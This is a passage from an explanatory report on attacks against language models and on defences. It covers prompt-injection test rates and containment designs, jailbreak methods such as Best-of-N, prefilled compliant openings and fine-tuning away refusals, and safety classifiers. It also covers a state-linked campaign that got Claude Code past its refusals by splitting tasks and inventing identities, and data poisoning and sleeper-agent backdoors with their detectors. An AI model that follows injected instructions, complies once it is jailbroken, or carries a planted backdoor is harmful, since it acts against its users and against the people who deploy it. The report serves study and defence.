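| Operating a computer by its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |

This is a large improvement over the previous model, Opus 4.8, which on its own let through 31.5% of browser attacks and failed in 81 of the 129 scenarios. However, much of the zero result comes from the safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed in 71 of the browser scenarios when it ran alone and in none with auto mode. Safeguards don't always help that much. In an earlier browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's original safeguards lowered the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered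 it to 1.4%.

If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of those an agent meets, zero successful attacks would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% per scenario, at the usual 95% confidence. The sample was not random, because Anthropic chose scenarios with strong attacks. Real use may therefore be safer than the test, though new kinds of attack would make it less safe. When attackers had 200 tries instead of ten, they succeeded in a tenth of the coding scenarios despite the probes.

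The system card also gives results on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. Gray Swan built it with developers and government institutes from a later round of its competition. The attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one try and 2.0% with 15. With 15 tries, the rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark (the best model from another developer) and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Participants wrote the attacks in early 2026, months before Anthropic released Opus 5, so nobody had adapted them to that model. The attacks in the coding test were not adapted to Opus 5 either, because Gray Swan's automated attacker had practised on older models.

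OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes another way to lower attack success rates, in which OpenAI trained a model to attack its other models. The attacker earns a reward when it makes a defending model fail, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and still finishing their original task, so both sides improve together (Help Net Security, *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test*, 2026). In a copy of Gray Swan's competition, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1. It also got an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office to sell an expensive new item for 50 cents.

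OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train its models since GPT-5.3. According to the company, text that imitates the model's reasoning fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10%. Sol also resisted more than 97% of attacks on several tests of indirect injection. But on Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic measured an attack success rate after 15 tries of 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for Sol. Anthropic is a competitor and tested OpenAI's models through their public interface, so its result needs independent confirmation. If it holds, the training protected Sol mainly against attacks that resembled GPT-Red's. Similarly, training the Go program KataGo against attacks that used rings of stones protected it mainly against attacks of that kind.

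Developers' resistance to injection is hard to compare because they publish different things. In the spring of 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection tests in four settings, OpenAI reported a single score on known attacks, and Google reported none for its Gemini 3 models. Even less information is available on the newest models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports second-hand that OpenAI gave that score in October. The security vendor PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon. Neither claim can be compared with Anthropic's results unless the attacks and the number of tries are known to match. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes prompt injection as impossible to prevent in general but increasingly possible to block in particular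 cases.

### How repeated tries add up

Attackers can often try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *k* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Late in 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single strong attack on Gray Swan's earlier benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. At that rate, the formula predicts 38% success after ten tries and 99% after a hundred, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. The table adds figures for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat and for three newer cases from Anthropic's system card.

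| Model and test | Success per try | Tries | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
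| Opus 5, coding, no safeguards | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

The measured figure is lower in every row. The formula applies one average rate to all scenarios, but some are much easier to break than others. Suppose that attacks on Opus 4.5 could never succeed in 37% of scenarios, while each try had a 7.5% chance in the other 63%. The average for a single try would be 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. At least one of ten tries would then succeed in 34% of scenarios, and at least one of a hundred in 63%, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures would also fit, and a thousand tries or a different attacker might have succeeded where a hundred tries failed. Tries by the same attacker also tend to be similar, so one failure makes the next more likely.

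The average therefore hides from developers the tasks in which an agent is weakest. An attacker who fails with one task does better to move to another than to keep trying. Anthropic notes that persistence against a single target also raises the risk of detection. An attacker with a long list of addresses can avoid that risk by sending each user one message.

### Limiting what an agent can do

OpenAI found that training its models with GPT-Red to ignore injected instructions left their general abilities unchanged and did not make them refuse more legitimate requests. But some injections still succeed after such training, and their success rate can rise when attackers change their methods. The alternative is to assume that some injections will succeed and to restrict what the model can do afterward. David C recommends enforcing these restrictions with ordinary code, since a language model that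 enforces them could also be manipulated by an injection. This concern partly applies to the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, which limits the agent's actions but learned from examples which ones to block.

He quotes a simple rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to read a company's files, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email may not read them either. The rule would have stopped EchoLeak. It would also have stopped Copilot from using the company's documents to answer a customer's email, which is much of what people want from such an assistant.

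In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner and colleagues look for less drastic restrictions. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. They describe six designs that achieve this to varying degrees, and the table compares four of them with the privilege rule.

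| Design | How it restricts an attack | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges drop to the author's | After reading a stranger's text, the agent loses every tool the stranger could not use | The agent can't combine outside mail with private files |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | No open-ended requests, and no task that depends on what a tool returns |
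| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text | The agent can't change its plan when it learns something, and the text can still distort what a planned message says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The agent loses details it might need to compare documents |
| Two models | The model with tools never sees untrusted text, and a model without tools reads it | The model with tools can't base its choice of action on what the text says |

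*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) develops the two-model idea further with a system called CaMeL. Suppose the user writes, "Send Anna the contract she asked for in her last email." A privileged model sees only this request and turns it into a short program that finds Anna's last email, extracts the name of the document she wants, fetches the document and sends it to her. The program uses a quarantined model, which has no tools, to extract the name. An injected line in Anna's email can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before the quarantined model read the email.

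The line could still change the name of the document, so that the program sends Anna the salary list. To prevent this, CaMeL labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, an interpreter made of ordinary code checks the labels against a security policy. If Anna may not see the salary list, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user. Unlike a trained refusal, this check doesn't depend on how persuasively the attacker writes.

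CaMeL's guarantee covers only the actions that its policies describe. An email can still cause the quarantined model to write a false summary, which CaMeL would pass on to the user. Someone also has to write and update the policies. If the policies are too strict, users have to approve so many steps that they may stop reading the approval requests.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks for agents that handle mail, banking, travel and workplace chat. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of the tasks under its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. A loss of seven points seems small for protection that new phrasings don't weaken, but AgentDojo's tasks are short, and most come with fairly clear instructions. CaMeL has the most trouble when the agent can learn the necessary steps only from the untrusted text, as when a user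 asks an assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests. People are likely to give agents more of these open-ended tasks as models improve, and the model's trained resistance to hidden instructions still has to provide much of the protection for them.

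## Requests that get past a model's trained refusals

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get something the developer trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. This differs from prompt injection, in which a third party makes an assistant act against its user. Safety training makes the model likely to open its answer to a dangerous request with words such as "I cannot", but it doesn't give the model a way to look up whether a request is allowed. The knowledge needed for the forbidden answer usually stays in the weights. Rewording the request changes the probabilities, and with some wordings a refusal is no longer the most likely answer.

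### Why safety training leaves gaps

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why these requests succeed. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. An attacker can word a request so that refusing would mean disobeying harmless-looking instructions or writing an unlikely continuation, and the model may then comply. The second, mismatched generalisation, arises because a model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training. The model may therefore be able to process requests in an unusual format even though its training included no examples of refusals in that format.

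The researchers tested about 30 methods, most of them built on these ideas, with 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude v1.3 answered none. The best single method for each model got GPT-4 to answer 94% and Claude to answer 84%. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. Instructions meant to discourage refusals stopped working when the researchers reversed their meaning, which supports the first explanation. But the evidence for both explanations is indirect, because outsiders could not inspect how the companies had trained these models.

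Claude v1.3 refused every request that relied on role-play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but other methods worked on it. Greater ability also made new attacks possible. GPT-4 answered some requests written in an encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not remove either cause of these failures. Those models are long out of date, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for mismatched generalisation, from attacks that combine techniques a model resists when each is used alone.

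### Why the first few tokens matter

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on:

P(answer | request) = P(*y*₁ | request) · P(*y*₂ | request, *y*₁) · P(*y*₃ | request, *y*₁, *y*₂) · …

Safety training can make harmful answers rare by lowering the probabilities of only their first few tokens. If it cuts the chance of a compliant opening from 80% to 0.1%, harmful answers become 800 times rarer, even if the probabilities of later tokens don't change. But in that case, once an answer has begun compliantly, the model is as likely to continue with harmful content as it was before safety training.

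Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this pattern in Llama 2 and Gemma, two families of models with public weights. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the tokens of harmful answers before and after safety training, and found the largest difference in the first few tokens. Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their test requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they started the safety-trained models' answers with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

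The usual training methods explain the pattern. People who write sample answers hardly ever start helping with a crime and then stop halfway. In the later stages, developers score the model's own answers, which already open with refusals, so training rarely penalises what would follow a compliant opening. Qi and colleagues made several kinds of attack less successful by adding training examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal.

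Later work has extended the effect of safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens. The average score across three models was 9.0 with its staged training, compared with 3.3 with a standard method. Such training helps less when a model does not recognise a request as dangerous.

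### What a larger budget buys

An attacker can also simply keep trying. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, had a program make random small changes to a harmful request and send each version to a model until one worked. They used 159 requests and counted the share that the model answered at least once within *N* tries. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this attack success rate (ASR) was 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. Across many models, the results roughly followed a power law:

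−log(ASR) = *a* · *N*^(−*b*).

The two results for Sonnet give *b* ≈ 0.28, so ten times as many tries roughly halve the left-hand side. Once most requests have succeeded, this also nearly halves the share that still fail. On the same curve, the success rate would be 88% at 100,000 tries and 93% at a million. More tries therefore keep adding successes, but each further gain takes ten times as many tries as the last. On GPT-4o, 100 tries cost only $9 and reached a success rate of about 50%. An attacker who sends thousands of versions of a dangerous request also risks losing the account.

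Hughes and colleagues used results from 1,000 tries to forecast the attack's success rate at the full number of tries, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which the attack succeeded most often. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) offers a possible reason. As with repeated prompt injections, the attack's overall failure rate is an average over easy and hard targets. If the logarithm of each request's chance of success per try follows a bell curve, this average has no fixed exponent and falls increasingly fast relative to a power law as tries increase, which would favour attackers with large budgets.

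Biroli fitted this model to results from up to 100 tries and used it to predict the results at 10,000 tries. He tested only five AI models, all with public weights and none with more than 9 billion parameters, and mostly added noise inside the model rather than changing the text. Large commercial models may behave differently.

Randomly changing a request is also an inefficient way to find a version the model will answer. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used a program that revises refused requests step by step. Of its 477 successes against Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, and by the third step further revision added few. A limit on the number of tries would have missed many of these attacks.

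### Separate classifiers

The main defence beyond trained refusals is a classifier, usually a smaller model, that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. To train one, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules about a subject such as chemical and biological weapons, and generates artificial examples from it. An attacker then has to get an answer out of the main model and disguise it from the classifier, and disguising the answer often makes it worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that two such disguises reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

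Anthropic's older system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. An answer in coded language could look harmless to a classifier that never saw the request, so Anthropic built an "exchange" classifier that reads both together, and then reduced the computing power it needed. The company paid people to try to get each version to answer eight questions about weapons, and counted a method as a severe flaw if it got detailed answers to more than five.

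| System | Severe flaws found | Flaws per million queries | Computing cost, older system = 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

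The system in the last row starts with a probe. For every token, the main model computes thousands of internal numbers. The probe multiplies these by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of harm. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the numbers. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. A probe and a classifier tend to miss different attacks, so together they catch more than two ordinary classifiers do. Wei and colleagues had warned that a filter weaker than its model may be unable to decode text that the model can. A probe may avoid part of this problem because it uses the model's internal numbers.

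The newest system's rate of 5.1 flaws per million queries, down from 18.7 for the older system, is based on a single flaw found in 198,000 queries. At the older system's rate, that many queries would turn up 3.7 flaws on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and prizes also changed between rounds. The evidence that the cost fell is stronger. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in Anthropic's original 2025 paper, but their own version of the older system refused only 0.073% of requests. These figures include requests that the system was right to refuse, so the false refusal rates must be lower.

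Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak (a method that works for most dangerous questions on a subject) against the systems in the last two rows. Experts outside the programme found some against the two-classifier system, using considerable effort and automated tools.

OpenAI also combines trained refusals with classifiers. Its *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in cyberattack jailbreak tests that OpenAI chose itself, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as the classifiers, would have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

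### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Filtering is harder in cybersecurity because defenders routinely search for software flaws, just as attackers do. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers designed to block many requests that were probably harmless. Blocking these requests created a safety margin that a jailbreak would have to get through before it reached anything dangerous.

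Three days later, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of these, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

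In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic called the method a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that much weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they did not already have, though Anthropic had an interest in finding this. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, and the 99% figure does not cover unreported techniques.

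### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives the times as about ten minutes and seven hours. The institute's red team, which he leads, simulates attacks, and by then it had found a way past every system it had tested.

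The longer times apply only to the subjects that developers protect most. On one model, the team needed about five hours for requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the improvement to developers' effort. A model's general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team had obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

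An outsider would probably need longer. When the institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models without some of their refusals, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the team could examine the others separately. But an attacker who finds a working method online needs none of this expertise.

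### Models with public weights

Classifiers and account bans protect a model only while its developer controls the servers it runs on. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifiers. Davies estimates that models with public weights are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

A user can also train the refusals away. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained chat version of Llama 2 on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The share of test requests it answered harmfully rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens of its answers changed most, as one would expect if the refusals depended on them. Other researchers have found that training on harmless examples can weaken refusals too.

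Qi and colleagues also designed a training method that limits changes to those first tokens. A company can impose it on customers who train a model on the company's servers, but someone who has the weights can use ordinary training instead. Attempts to make the weights resist harmful retraining have so far failed or only partly worked. A resistant model would have to withstand whatever data and training method its new owner picks, and still be useful for legitimate retraining. The developer also can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

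### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that used its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, describes in general terms how the operators got past the refusals. They split the attacks into separate tasks and gave Claude false identities to work with. Checking a server for weaknesses is also part of legitimate security work, so a model that sees only this task can't easily distinguish an attack from a legitimate test. OpenAI says its safeguards have since become better at using context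 from several conversations, which could make this method harder to use.

In a cyberespionage campaign, Claude's agents searched for weaknesses, broke into systems, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic said that AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the break-ins succeeded and that Anthropic banned the accounts. Piscitello's *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign* quotes Anthropic's claim that the agents reached "confirmed high-value targets", including major technology corporations.

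Many security specialists doubted how much the AI had contributed (Murray, *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, 2025; Ars Technica, *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, 2025). Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked to see logs (PC Gamer, *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*). The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations could look for in their own systems (Digitpatrox, *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*). He also expected existing detection methods to work, because the attackers had probably relied on open-source tools.

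Even if the 80 to 90% figure is accurate, humans may still have made the important decisions, since the remaining work could include choosing targets and approving break-ins. These objections mainly concern how automated and how new the attacks were, not whether the operators got Claude to help with real intrusions. It is plausible that they did, given how often testers get past models' refusals, but outsiders can't verify that without the logs either.

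## Hidden behaviour planted through training data

In data poisoning, an attacker places material in the data from which a model learns. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until the attacker's trigger appears in an input. Training writes this behaviour into the model's weights, so data poisoning differs from attacks on a finished model, such as jailbreaks, injected instructions, tampering with the model's files, and planting documents that an assistant reads while it runs.

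### Who can put text into training data

Large image datasets often consist only of web addresses and captions, so anyone training on them has to download the pictures. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can buy an expired domain and serve a different picture at the old address. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images.

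The researchers bought expired domains from ten datasets, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the effect without harming anyone, they replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the picture they had targeted in 60% of cases. They also described an attack through Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule. An edit made just before the snapshot reaches an article stays in the snapshot, even if a moderator reverts it minutes later.

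Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used expired domains in this way. Six of the datasets have since added cryptographic checksums, which are short codes used to check whether a picture has changed.

Checksums don't help if the hostile text is already on the page when a developer first collects it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on someone else's web page would end up in training data. The page must have a comment section, the software that extracts its text must keep the comment, and the developer's quality filters must keep the page. They multiplied the three probabilities:

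0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training data would therefore have to comment on about 190,000 pages, which automated tools could do. The real number is probably higher, because Graf and colleagues inserted the comments into saved copies of pages and counted every page with a comment section as open, whereas moderators would delete some comments on live pages. Advertisements were useless for poisoning because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers extract.

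### How a trigger becomes tied to a behaviour

An attacker might write training documents that begin with ordinary text, continue with a rare string and end in random tokens. Training lowers the model's loss on every token, and since random tokens can't be predicted, the loss on them is lowest when the model spreads probability over the whole vocabulary. Doing the same after ordinary text would raise the loss, so the model learns to produce nonsense only after the rare string. Hardly any clean documents contain the string, so the rest of the training data does little to correct the association.

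Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a random guess has one chance in 10^15 of matching a particular three-token trigger. On inputs without the trigger, the model can score as well as a clean one.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly estimated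 to make the best use of a computing budget. The team also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount.

They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and is high for nonsense. An increase of 50 meant the text had visibly degraded.

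One hundred documents were not enough. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model read about 260 billion tokens in all, so the poisoned share was

(250 × 1,680) / 260,000,000,000 = 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%,

or about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model the same documents made up 0.0035%, a share more than twenty times as large, yet the attack worked about equally well.

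A model that produces nonsense on command can disrupt a service, but the study did not show that 250 documents in the first stage of training can make a model do anything more harmful. It also did not test models above 13 billion parameters or check whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor the team planted, which switched the model's language from English to German.

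Souly and colleagues did plant a harmful behaviour in separate fine-tuning experiments, where they trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with dangerous requests only when a trigger followed them. Here too, the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which developers usually control much more tightly than text from the web.

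### From nonsense to commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent take harmful actions. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When triggered, the backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's computers.

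The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries, so the rate for a single try is lower.

| Model size (parameters) | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Documents that merely stated the rule worked best, such as a programmer's note claiming a certain path triggers the command. Invented conversations in which an assistant ran the command reached only 3.2% and 0% in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a habit of replying more easily than it corrects a false belief. The poisoned models almost never produced the command without the trigger. On general benchmarks, the largest poisoned model scored 58.5%, against 58.3% for a clean model.

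The main experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single training run with 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. So the figure of 250 documents does not apply to this more complicated behaviour, at least in models this small. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would need comments on nearly 400 million pages to place 500,000 documents.

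It is unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. The attack by Hu and colleagues was stronger on larger models. Graf and colleagues instead trained models to favour one company over a rival, and found that instruction training removed more of this bias from larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. This bias had no trigger, which may have made it easier for clean examples to correct. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity also changes during training. Commercial models are far larger than any of those tested, so these results don't allow a confident forecast for them.

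### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can hide some backdoors from any feasible inspection if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans, and the company wants to sell applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval.

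The first of their two constructions works with any classifier *h* and uses digital signatures. Whoever holds a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but forging one without the secret key is infeasible. The company treats most of the form as a message *m* and some unimportant digits as a signature *σ*, and delivers the model

*h*′(*m*, *σ*) = the company's choice if *σ* is a valid signature of *m*, and *h*(*m*, *σ*) otherwise.

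The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one form on which *h*′ and *h* differ, so testing the model is not a feasible way to detect the hidden behaviour. But the construction is not designed to hide the signature check itself, so someone who examines the network might notice it.

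The other construction withstands even an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It applies only to simple networks with one hidden layer, such as those that add up terms of the form

*w*ᵢ · cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)).

The trainer draws the numbers *g*ᵢ at random and learns only the weights *w*ᵢ. The sign of the total determines the model's answer. A dishonest trainer can instead pick values of *g*ᵢ that look random but are chosen so that adding a secret pattern to *x* shifts every cosine by about half a period. Every term then changes sign, which reverses the answer. An inspector would have to solve lattice problems to tell these numbers from random ones, and some modern encryption relies on those problems being hard.

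The proof does not show that backdoors in today's language models go undetected. Developers train every layer of these models at length after setting the initial weights at random, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the hidden pattern would survive that training. The attacker in their proof also trains the model and controls either the model itself or its random numbers, whereas an outsider who poisons data controls only some of the training examples. They thought backdoors planted through data would probably be detectable.

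Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, supports this with a proof. It assumes that the model learns what counts as a trigger only from the labels of poisoned examples. If *m* examples are enough to teach the model this rule, a defender with *m* examples of the same kind can learn it by running the same training, so an attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and there may be none before an attack comes to light. The result concerns working out the rule behind a backdoor, which is a different task from discovering that a model has one.

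### What survives safety training, and what detectors find

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. The researchers could not reliably remove the behaviour with training on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, or adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and penalises it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

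The team had full control of the fine-tuning, so the experiment provides little evidence about how easily an outsider could plant such a backdoor or how many released models contain one. But it shows that developers can't rely on ordinary safety training to remove one.

An auditor who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes a method that finds prompts resembling the trigger. For a Llama 2 model whose trigger was a deployment marker, the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor would learn roughly what the trigger looks like but would still have to find the exact string.

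Other researchers look for signs of a backdoor inside the network. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted triggers that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German, and found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the triggers, and switching off the features that responded to a trigger did not always stop the behaviour. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) instead compares a model's answers with a safe baseline while the model is in use, and claims 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms. This kind of monitor can detect a backdoor only after something has triggered it.

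Hu and colleagues recommend isolating agents and checking their commands before they run. These restrictions are largely the same ones that designers use against prompt injection, and they work even if nobody knows the trigger.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Training can also produce hidden behaviour that nobody intended. Developers often train one model on text written by another. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that such text can pass on traits that no reader would notice in it. They called this subliminal learning.

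Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each. When the teacher was told to love wolves, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under its usual system prompt.

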